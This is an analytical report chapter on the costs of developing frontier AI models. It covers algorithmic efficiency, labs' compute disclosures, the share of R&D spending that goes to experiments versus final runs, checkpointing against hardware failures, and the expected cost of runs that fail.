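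A small experiment suggests that better data contributed more to the pretraining gains than better model designs did. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so the combined gain was about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year.

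Their runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the run priced above. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, and that the main value of design research was making larger runs possible. Large training runs can run out of memory or become numerically unstable, among other failures, and much of the research went into preventing these failures.

For a fixed target, the savings compound. If hardware price-performance improves by 1.49x a year and methods by 6x, the cost of matching the $22 million run falls to $2.5 million after one year and about $280,000 after two. With the older estimate of 2.7x for methods, it falls to $5.6 million and then $1.4 million. A developer gets these savings only if it knows the better methods, which cost money to find.

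Progress in pretraining may have sped up in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly each model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR, reports that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February than it did from 2022 to 2025. But loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, and progress on wider measures of capability has not sped up as much, so the sevenfold figure does not translate directly into a new efficiency rate.

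### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published a figure that gives outsiders an unusual check on their estimates. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less" and reports the company's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

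A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H800s would cost about $225 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Anthropic spent at least $6.0 billion on computing for purposes other than serving customers in the first half of 2026, so even a run of this size would be under 4% of that spending.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* ("Anthropic says most Claude models this year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs", 2026). Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs on LessWrong, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he cut his estimate from the output of about 50,000 H100s to that of about 25,000.

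Anthropic said the 10²⁶ limit holds for "most" of its models, and Nesov points out that the largest ones, such as Fable, may have used more. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the limit may not hold for them. He could not check his belief, since most laboratories keep their training compute secret.

### Why record runs still cost more

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final run, for models among the ten that used the most compute at their release, had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0x to 2.9x). They used the ownership method, but rental prices gave almost the same growth, 2.5x a year. Longer runs account for a factor of about 1.2 in the yearly growth, and larger clusters for the remaining factor of 2. Epoch AI's figure of 3.5x a year is higher partly because it covers only language models since 2020.

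Costs rise despite better chips and methods because the leading developers keep building more capable models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 points a year. A developer that kept its training compute constant would gain only about 0.30 points a year from better methods. After two years it would be half a point behind the leaders, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

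Keeping up requires another 0.25 points a year from compute. With a *k* of 0.168, that takes about 4.5 times as much computation each year. Chips that are 1.49 times better value reduce the increase in spending to about threefold. Efficient methods still leave an incentive to spend, because a competitor can use them on a larger run.

The record cost of a final training run has grown by about 2x a year since GPT-4, more slowly than the 2.4x trend. Cottier and colleagues put GPT-4's final run at $40 million in 2023 and projected that the record would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's data, puts the record in July 2026 at about $400 million, roughly ten times the GPT-4 figure. The 2.4x trend would have given $740 million by then.

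The record training cost may have stopped rising. In 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of xAI's Grok 4 at around $500 million, about the same as the record in Poleg's data a year later. However, the data cover only some models, and developers publish less than they used to, so a more expensive run could be missing.

The most expensive model is often not the best one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly beat its competitors' best models on benchmarks. The price of the most expensive training run is therefore a poor estimate of what it costs to train a leading model.

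### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then new reinforcement-learning techniques made extra post-training compute much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

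Epoch illustrates this with rough numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, the new techniques could match it with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The final run would cost $22 million instead of $202 million.

Kaplan's data show the same effect. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, 137 to 149. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic did not test every model under the same settings, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

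OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch argues that it lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, each slower and more expensive, and more high-quality tasks than OpenAI had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch was unsure how much that mattered.

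Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary because post-training was growing from a very small base. It cites an estimate that developers could scale post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending on post-training would grow from $2 million to $2 billion within a year, so it would soon match spending on pretraining, and further growth would raise the total cost.

The smaller final run probably did not make GPT-5 cheaper to develop. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's R&D compute spending, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

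## Counting the experiments

OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only a few hundred million of that went to the final training run of GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period. Most of the rest went to computing that never became part of a released model. Anyone estimating the cost of building a frontier model has to include that computing and also ask how much of it the developer could have done without.

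### What developers buy before the final run

Ablations take up much of the early work. A team with ten ideas for improving a model's design, data or settings might train one model with all ten, then ten more, each leaving out a different idea, to see which removals do harm. At the prices used earlier (25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour), a final run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million and a test a thousandth of that size costs about $22,000. The eleven tests cost about $250,000, but they can miss ideas that help only in combination. Testing every combination of the ten ideas takes 1,024 runs, which at that size would cost about $23 million, slightly more than the final run.

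Tests closer to full size are more informative but much more expensive. Eleven runs at a tenth of full size would cost $25 million. Developers therefore try many ideas in small runs and promote only the best to larger ones. The table shows a case in which one idea in ten advances from each size to the next.

| Size of each run (FLOP) | Number of runs | Cost of each run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
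| 10²² | 1,000 | $22,000 | $22 million |
| 10²³ | 100 | $220,000 | $22 million |
| 10²⁴ | 10 | $2.2 million | $22 million |
| 10²⁵ (final run) | 1 | $22 million | $22 million |

The final run is a quarter of this $90 million bill. Its share depends on how well the small tests separate good ideas from bad ones. If one idea in five survives each step, the team makes 200 runs at 10²³ FLOP and 40 at 10²⁴. The bill then doubles to $180 million, and the final run's share falls to 12.5%.

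The largest tests are usually de-risking runs, which developers use to check whether a planned large run will work. These combine all the chosen ideas and use the same software and chips as the final run. A de-risking run a tenth of full size on 1,000 chips takes 47 days, as long as the full run on 10,000, so a team in a hurry has to rent more chips.

R&D compute also covers synthetic data, which took the Olmo team 4.9 million GPU-hours, and models that the developer never releases. Some of those models disappoint, and others are used only inside the company, for example to generate training data for smaller models. A newer use is running AI agents that help researchers write code and run tests. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of this compute a day. That comes to more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days.

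Some of the chips are idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for companies to publish how they use their chips, counts spare machines, breakdowns and newly delivered racks as idle compute. In its made-up example of a company's disclosure, 7% of the chips are idle. A company that rents chips also pays for the hours they are idle.

### Why small tests cannot replace large ones

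Some ideas lose their value as models grow, and others start to work only at a certain size, so developers cannot do all their testing on the smallest models.

Suppose an idea lowers a model's loss by 0.05 in a run of 10²² FLOP, and the gain shrinks by 0.02 with every tenfold increase in size. The gain is 0.03 at 10²³ FLOP and 0.01 at 10²⁴, but in the final run at 10²⁵ the idea raises the loss by 0.01. A team that tested it only at the smaller sizes would see a gain every time and include it in the final run, its most expensive. If an idea instead hurt small runs and helped large ones, the team would drop it after the first test.

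A team can extend the trend from its small tests, but doing so quickly magnifies measurement errors. Two runs that differ only in their random starting point give slightly different losses. If each measured gain is uncertain by 0.01, a forecast for 10²⁵ from tests at 10²² and 10²³ is uncertain by about 0.036, more than three times the harm it is meant to detect. Using tests at 10²³ and 10²⁴ instead lowers the uncertainty to about 0.022. Repeating the small tests also reduces this error, but the forecast will still be wrong if the trend changes at a size nobody has tried.

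In reinforcement learning, a small model that never solves a hard task produces no successful attempts to learn from, so a technique that would work well on a large model can look useless on a small one. The opposite error is also possible. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. If so, experiments on small models would overstate how much it helps large ones.

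*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates how much computation went into developing each one. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. Since a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, the cost of developing such an improvement rises by about a third a year (2 ÷ 1.49 = 1.34). The list covers only pretraining ideas that worked, so it leaves out what developers spend on ideas that fail.

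### Final runs as a share of R&D compute

Epoch AI has estimated the share of R&D compute spending that went to final runs at three companies. It began with OpenAI, and Denain and Wu added MiniMax and Z.ai after the two Chinese companies published their accounts.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute spending | about $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Period of spending | January–December 2024 | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
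| Release dates of the models counted | April 2024–March 2025 | January–December 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, implied | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

OpenAI's $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. According to the reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training and $1 billion on computing for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would put 2024 spending on research computing at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If the cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share of final runs 8%, compared with $4 billion and 12% if it was not spread at all. The documents also included forecasts for the last quarter of the year.

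Most of the $480 million was spent on GPT-4.5. Epoch knew more about the chips OpenAI used for this model than about its FLOP count, so it multiplied the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the rental price ($1.50 to $3 an hour). Multiplying the geometric means of the three ranges gives about $390 million. For most of the other models, Epoch estimated FLOP and converted them to dollars with the same kind of formula as in the last chapter. Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

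#### Matching spending to models

A company pays for a model months before it releases it, so Epoch compared each period of spending with the models that came out about a quarter later. GPT-4.5's training probably ended in September 2024, but OpenAI did not release the model until February 2025. If Epoch had counted only models released in 2024, the share of final runs at OpenAI would have dropped from 9.6% to roughly 2%.

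The one-quarter lag is a rough average, and for GPT-4.5 the lag was nearer five months. Assuming too short a lag matches models with later spending. Because these companies spend more each quarter, this understates the share spent on final runs.

#### Simulating the uncertainty

Denain and Wu did not know the chip prices, the utilisation or, for some models, the FLOP count, so they used a Monte Carlo simulation. They computed the share 50,000 times, each time drawing a price, a utilisation rate and any missing FLOP counts at random from the ranges they considered likely. The middle result is their estimate, and the spread of results indicates how far off it could be.

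In each repetition they applied the same price and the same utilisation to all of a company's models. They reasoned that prices and utilisation depend mostly on the market and the period, so an error for one model probably applies to all of them. If they had drawn a separate price for every model, high and low draws would have cancelled out, and the total would have looked more certain than it was.

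#### The video model

MiniMax's share depends on one model, its video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu's middle estimate of its cost is $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. If MiniMax's other models cost $17 million, that range alone would move the share between 16% and 48%. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls from 22.6% to 12.2% (90% interval 6.4% to 23.5%), close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai.

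The 12.2% figure is too low for MiniMax's other work because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final run but could not remove the experiments that led to it. They kept Hailuo in their main estimate partly because it brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and companies tend to spend more on training models that earn more.

MiniMax's total spending is also in doubt. Denain and Wu describe the $141 million as twelve months of spending, but Epoch's breakdown of the company's costs gave $142 million for the last nine of those months alone. If MiniMax spent another $20 million in the first three months, final runs would account for about 20% of the total.

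### What the shares leave out

The estimates are shares of dollars, and final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP. Chips do less work per hour during experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Suppose a company spends $10 million on final runs at 25% utilisation and $90 million on experiments at 10%. Final runs are then 10% of its spending but 22% of its computation. Multiplying a model's FLOP count by ten to estimate all the FLOP behind it will therefore give too high a figure.

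The remaining share, about 90% at OpenAI, also covers very different activities. Epoch AI combined "training" and "research" because it does not know how OpenAI separates them. The money could have gone to tests for GPT-4.5, basic research that might lead to a product years later, or large models that OpenAI had not yet released. A model trained in late 2024 and released in the summer of 2025 would count as an experiment in the 2024 estimate, even though it was a final run.

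Denain and Wu also excluded models that companies sell to particular customers without a public release, but thought this would make little difference. Z.ai's spending figure includes only computing it bought from other companies. It leaves out research on Z.ai's own machines, so the 12.3% is probably somewhat too high.

These gaps affect estimates that use the shares to scale up the price of a final run. The shares imply that total R&D compute cost about 10 times as much as final runs at OpenAI, 8 times as much at Z.ai and 4 times as much at MiniMax. For the Olmo 3 family, the ratio was between 5 and 6, measured in GPU-hours. Each of these multiples covers all the models a company released in a year, so applying it to each model separately counts shared research more than once.

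### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published figures on how it used its own compute during the week of 13 to 20 July, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. About 6% of its compute for AI R&D went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Anthropic: Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work"). The share was about 12% when counting only the R&D that AI systems led.

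Anthropic called these figures conservative because it excluded work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute for its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. It also said that safety research usually takes much less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute understates its safety effort.

Neither percentage separates final runs from experiments, so they cannot replace Epoch's estimates. A single week is also a poor guide to a year, since the shares shift whenever the company starts or finishes a large training run. The method would be useful if Anthropic applied it to more categories over a longer period. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. According to 박정환's post on a Korean programmers' forum,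 *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), outsiders could check the shares only if Anthropic published its category definitions alongside them and somebody reclassified a random sample of the work.

OpenAI has disclosed how its chip allocation changed in the week after 7 August 2026, when it moved its Astra model into more secure environments because of early evidence that the model might have critical abilities in cyberattack. The chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. These numbers imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

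The only estimates of Google DeepMind's computing power come from outside the company and cover the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts research and serving together, and Epoch AI is unsure how much of the laboratory's work supports Google's other products. A cost table for DeepMind therefore has to use another company's R&D share.

### Is the spending required?

OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, even as chips became cheaper. Epoch estimates that the company's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 384,000 H100s at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Both the bill and the capacity include computing used to serve customers. Whether experiments are a persistent cost depends on why companies keep buying more computing capacity.

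One explanation is that an earlier release earns more. By Thompson's figures, the price of a given level of AI performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At those rates, a model that arrives three months late sells for 33–44% less. If a developer expects $1 billion of sales in a model's first quarter, experiments that bring the release forward by three months are worth $330 million to $440 million in that quarter, assuming it sells the same volume either way. On this argument, the budget is a business decision about speed, and a company that could accept a slower pace could spend much less.

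A simple model of research gives a sense of how much slower. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

*progress* ∝ *labour*^0.55 × *R&D compute*^0.45

In the equation, extra researchers help little if they have too few chips to test their ideas on, and extra chips help little without good experiments to run on them. If a company halves its R&D compute and keeps its staff, progress slows to 73% of its former rate (0.5^0.45). With a tenth of the compute, it slows to 35%.

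The same equation explains why the bill stays high when chips get cheaper. A company gets the most for its research money when the last dollar spent on staff adds as much progress as the last dollar spent on compute. With these exponents, that happens when compute takes 45% of the research budget, whatever a chip-hour costs. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation as before, the company spends the same amount and progresses about 20% faster. If it only wanted to keep its old rate of progress, it could cut the whole research budget by 16%.

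Tadepalli presents the equation as one way to model research, and its exponents do not fit the available financial accounts very well. Excluding final training runs, compute made up about 70% of combined spending on compute and staff at both MiniMax and Z.ai. If the exponent for compute were 0.7, halving compute would slow progress to 62% of its previous rate. Experiments would then be harder to do without, but the company could still choose to run fewer of them.

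OpenAI's week in August is also weak evidence that the number of experiments is a choice. When the company restricted work on Astra, it quickly found other uses for most of the chips, so it had many experiments worth trying rather than a fixed set it had to complete. But OpenAI rents most of its computing on long contracts, so leaving the chips idle would have saved it little money. The week shows only that more experiments were available, not whether OpenAI needed them.

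The opposing argument is that the cost of an improvement includes the failed experiments, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. If one idea in twenty survives testing, a developer has to pay for twenty tests to get one improvement. Barnett's results suggest that this cost is rising for the more demanding improvements. Denain and Wu add that companies at the frontier have to spend heavily to find out which of many plausible directions work at scale, whereas a follower can learn some of the answers from them.

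The best evidence for this view comes from Olmo 3. The Allen Institute was not competing for customers and its models were small, but at $2 per GPU-hour, experiments and failed runs still made up about $13.7 million of the $16.7 million cost. Some of that spending could have been wasteful, but commercial rivalry cannot explain why so much of the money went to finding out what to train.

Experiments therefore probably have to take up a large share of development spending, but that doesn't mean they have to cost any particular amount. Olmo 3 needed millions of dollars of experiments, while OpenAI spent billions. Most of that gap exists because OpenAI was trying to build something better than any existing model, and to do it before its competitors.

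Competition also limits each company's choices. Anthropic expects its compute allocation to change if the leading companies agree to slow down together, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026. Dean and Larsen illustrate such an agreement with a company that cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute and uses 51% to serve customers. A company that did this alone would fall behind, so each leading company is nearly required to keep up its research spending, even though they could reduce it together.

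A cost table therefore has to list the developer's target before the experiments row. If the target is fixed, so is the amount of testing needed, and the price of that testing falls by about a third a year as chips improve. A developer that wants to stay among the leaders should budget at least as much for experiments next year as this year, because its rivals will use their savings from cheaper chips to run more tests.

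## Allowing for failed runs

Some of the R&D compute that does not go into a released model is used in large training runs that go wrong. How much a developer should set aside for them depends on the cause. Faulty hardware can interrupt a run, usually setting it back by minutes or hours. Training can become unstable, so that the model gets worse and staff have to resume from an earlier point. Or the run can finish but produce a model that is not good enough to release, and the developer may lose everything it spent on the run.

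### Interruptions and checkpoints

Each chip in a training run normally processes a share of the data, and all the chips exchange results before the next step begins, so one broken chip stops the rest. Developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the state of its training, so that after a failure they can load the last one and repeat only the work done since then.

Saving often takes time away from training, but saving rarely means more work to repeat. The Young–Daly rule, named after papers from 1974 and 2006, gives the best compromise:

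*best interval* = √(2 × *saving time* × *mean time between failures*)

Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, derive it from the time lost per failure:

*lost time* = (*F* ÷ *c*) × *s* + *c* ÷ 2 + *r*

Here *F* is the mean time between failures, *c* the interval between checkpoints, *s* the time each save takes and *r* the time to restart. The system saves *F* ÷ *c* times between failures, which takes *Fs* ÷ *c* in total. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval, so the system repeats half an interval's work. Restarting takes the same time however often the system saves. As the interval grows, saving time falls at a rate of *Fs* ÷ *c*² and repeated work rises at a rate of ½. The total time lost is smallest where the two rates are equal, at *c* = √(2*Fs*).

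Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s, or one every 3.1 hours (186 minutes). If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

| Interval | Time spent saving | Time repeating work | Total lost, before restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10.0% | 2.7% | 12.7% |
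| 19 minutes | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10.4% |
| 30 minutes | 3.3% | 8.1% | 11.4% |
| 60 minutes | 1.7% | 16.2% | 17.8% |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the 54 days would have cost about $42 million, so a 10% loss comes to about $4 million, or $10,000 per interruption.

Meta did better than this, reporting that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training, even after restarts. Its saves must therefore have paused training for much less than a minute. Saxena and colleagues note that these pauses typically last seconds, because most of the saving happens in the background. With a 10-second pause, the best interval between saves is 8 minutes and the loss is 4%. That would leave Meta up to about 10 minutes to recover from each of its 466 interruptions, 47 of them planned.

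### Why larger clusters fail more often

According to *FFTrainer* (2025), a typical GPU runs for 80,000 to 100,000 hours before it fails. With 16,384 GPUs running together, one should fail every 4.9 to 6.1 hours. GPU problems caused 59% of the unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training, or one every 5.3 hours.

If each chip is equally reliable, a cluster with four times as many chips fails four times as often. At the best interval between saves, the share of time lost is √(2*s* ÷ *F*) + *r* ÷ *F*. Using four times as many chips therefore doubles the loss from saving and repeated work but quadruples the loss from restarts, so restart time matters most at large scale.

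Restarts also get slower as the number of GPUs grows. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, a paper mainly by Meta engineers, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) found that GPUs took 17 seconds to set up their connections to one another when there were 16,000 of them, and about 200 seconds when there were 98,000. The first training step after a restart can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal one. Altogether, recovery took up to 10 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues put the gap between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, so a 10-minute recovery would leave 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training. That figure doesn't account for time spent saving progress and repeating lost work.

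Salpekar and colleagues divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts, and the others continue with slightly less total capacity. This cut the pause to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run that needs 72 million useful GPU-hours would cost $180 million instead of $327 million. They measured the pauses in a single experiment on 98,000 GPUs and tested the effect on model quality on only 256.

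The table compares Meta's runs over five years. The oldest is OPT-175B, for which *OPT* (2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months. The interruption rate for the 32,000-GPU job is based on an assumed eight GPUs per server.

| Run | GPUs | Time between interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Useful training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 2021–22 | 992 | 14 hours | 14,000 | 52–59% |
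| Llama 3, published 2024 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | over 90% |
| Later job, published 2026 | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Full restarts, published 2026 | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 44% |
| Partial restarts, published 2026 | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 | 80% |

Meta's clusters lost less time as they grew to 32,000 GPUs, because the hardware became more reliable and restarts got faster. The 18-minute figure does not fit that trend. If 100,000 GPUs failed at the same rate per chip as the 32,000-GPU job, failures would be about 50 minutes apart, and even 10-minute restarts would leave 80% useful time. New hardware may explain part of the difference. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes an OpenAI team member who said in a talk that failure rates with a new generation of chips are "quite significant earlier in the run" and drop later. The estimate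 of 44% useful time is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

#### How developers reduce the losses

The simplest protection is spare machines. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 machines with 480 GPUs that had hardware problems almost every week. The run kept four more machines in reserve, which added about 7% to the number of machines to pay for.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also keeps spare machines tested and ready. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save a checkpoint after every step using less than 0.9% of training time, so a failure destroys very little work. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent 97% of its time on useful training. When the system cannot identify the faulty machine quickly, it removes a whole group of suspect machines, because leaving thousands of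 GPUs idle during a search costs more than losing a few good machines.

Some failures can be fixed without replacing hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of a 256-GPU cluster where it fixed 73%. Developers can also remove unreliable parts before they cause more failures. Faulty GPU computation was the most common cause of interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job until Meta began aggressively isolating faulty GPUs. It then fell to fourth place, and memory faults became the most common cause.

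A newcomer should budget for larger losses than Meta reports, partly because these measures take years of engineering. OPT-175B is a better guide to a first attempt. Its training run took 56 to 63 days to do about 33 days of work, according to *OPT-175B*, a page on the engineer Glenn Lockwood's website that compares the computation the model needed with the speed of its chips.

### Unstable training

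Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, and the learning rate sets the size of each step. If the steps are too large, or a batch of data is unusual, the loss can rise instead of falling, and it may not recover without help. When this happened repeatedly on OPT-175B, Meta's staff resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the trouble, with a lower learning rate. They also reduced the cap on how far any one batch could move the parameters, from 1.0 to 0.3. A 114-page logbook records the work of the engineers on call.

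Restarting from an older checkpoint costs more. A $200 million run that lasts 100 days costs $2 million a day, so going back three days wastes $6 million, or 3% of the budget. Each day the chips sit idle during diagnosis wastes another $2 million.

Experience can remove much of this cost. Two years after OPT-175B, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model with few loss spikes and no interventions to correct diverging training. The company started with small batches of data and doubled the batch size twice during the run, which made the early stages more stable.

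Some instability starts in the hardware. In silent data corruption, a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 interruptions to Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Engineers traced the interruptions to seven machines, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. If nobody notices such an error for hours, the latest checkpoints contain it too, so developers need to keep older ones.

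Software can produce the same symptoms. During the GPT-4.5 run, training crashed about once every hundred to thousand steps, a rate that OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, called "very easy to dismiss" in remarks quoted on Lockwood's page *GPT-4.5*. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the fewest votes went to the correct one, a fault in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source software that most developers use for training. Fixing it removed several problems that had looked unrelated. Training was also far slower than planned at first. Tootoonchian recalled that the estimated time to completion was at one stage something like two years, before fixes made during the run shortened it.

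Stopping for every warning would also be expensive. One team member said that things that looked very bad turned out to be fine about half the time.

### Runs that finish but disappoint

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is the best-documented recent case. Meta reportedly postponed the model's release from April 2025 to June, then to "fall or later", after engineers struggled to improve it (Nusca, 2025, *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Analytics India Magazine, citing the New York Times, reported that Meta had finished training the model but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and that staff later stopped testing it.

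In *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) blame several decisions about the run. Meta had the model read long texts in separate blocks to save memory, so words at the start of a block had little access to earlier text. This made long chains of reasoning harder, and Meta lacked tests that would have revealed the problem in advance. Partway through training, Meta changed how the model assigned work to its specialised parts. It also switched to text from its own web crawler, which the team struggled to clean. Some design choices were adopted without proper ablations. Meta has not confirmed this account, which does not involve faulty hardware.

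The 32,000-GPU job in Salpekar and colleagues' paper was probably Behemoth. Meta says it trained Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs, and the job's model had 2 trillion parameters, the same size as Behemoth. At $2 per GPU-hour, each month of training cost about $46 million. If it was the same run, interruptions wasted only $1.4 million to $2.3 million a month, but the run failed to produce a model that Meta wanted to release.

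Meta did recover something from Behemoth. Patel and colleagues report that it used the model's outputs to train two smaller models, Maverick and Scout, which it released. But Fortune (2026) describes the Llama 4 family as "widely panned as a dud", and Meta spent billions of dollars on staff and equipment for a new AI unit before the company was competitive again.

Whether a run has failed also depends on what other companies have released by the time it ends. In March 2026, Meta delayed a model code-named Avocado until at least May, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. In internal tests, Avocado beat Google's Gemini 2.5 but not the newer Gemini 3.0. A developer aiming to match Gemini 2.5 would have counted the same run as a success.

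GPT-4.5 is a more ambiguous case. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in an interview that it performed in line with the company's projections (Kantrowitz, 2025, *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*). But customers paid 10 to 15 times as much per token as for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, and within months GPT-5 did better with less training compute. Chen also said that OpenAI often stops, analyses and restarts its large runs, as it did with GPT-4. A restart is therefore a normal expense, not a sign that a run has failed.

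### The expected cost

Suppose a run costs *C* and works with probability *p*, and the developer tries again after each failure. The expected cost, *E*, is the first attempt plus a chance of 1 − *p* of having to start over:

*E* = *C* + (1 − *p*) × *E*, so *E* = *C* ÷ *p*

A $200 million run, about the size of Epoch AI's illustrative figure for GPT-4.5, costs an average of $286 million per success if it works 70% of the time. If $50 million of tests raise the odds to 90%, the average falls to $272 million, including the tests. The tests save money if they raise the odds to at least 85%. These odds are illustrative because developers do not publish their success rates.

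The formula assumes that a failed run continues to the end, as Behemoth reportedly did. If staff can recognise and stop a bad run halfway through, each failure wastes $100 million. The expected cost is then $243 million without tests and $261 million with them, so the tests no longer pay on average. At these odds, they are worth buying only if a failed run would use at least about 79% of its budget before anyone stopped it.

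Average costs also leave out the risk of running out of money. With $200 million and no tests, a developer has a 30% chance of ending up with nothing. Reducing that chance to 9% without tests takes $400 million, enough for two attempts. With tests, $250 million reduces it to 10%. The average saving of $14 million therefore greatly understates the value of tests to an organisation that can afford only one attempt.

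The attempts may not be independent either. If the design was wrong, repeating the run will produce the same bad model, so the developer first has to pay for experiments to find out what went wrong. A developer can also learn enough from a failed run to make the next one more likely to work.

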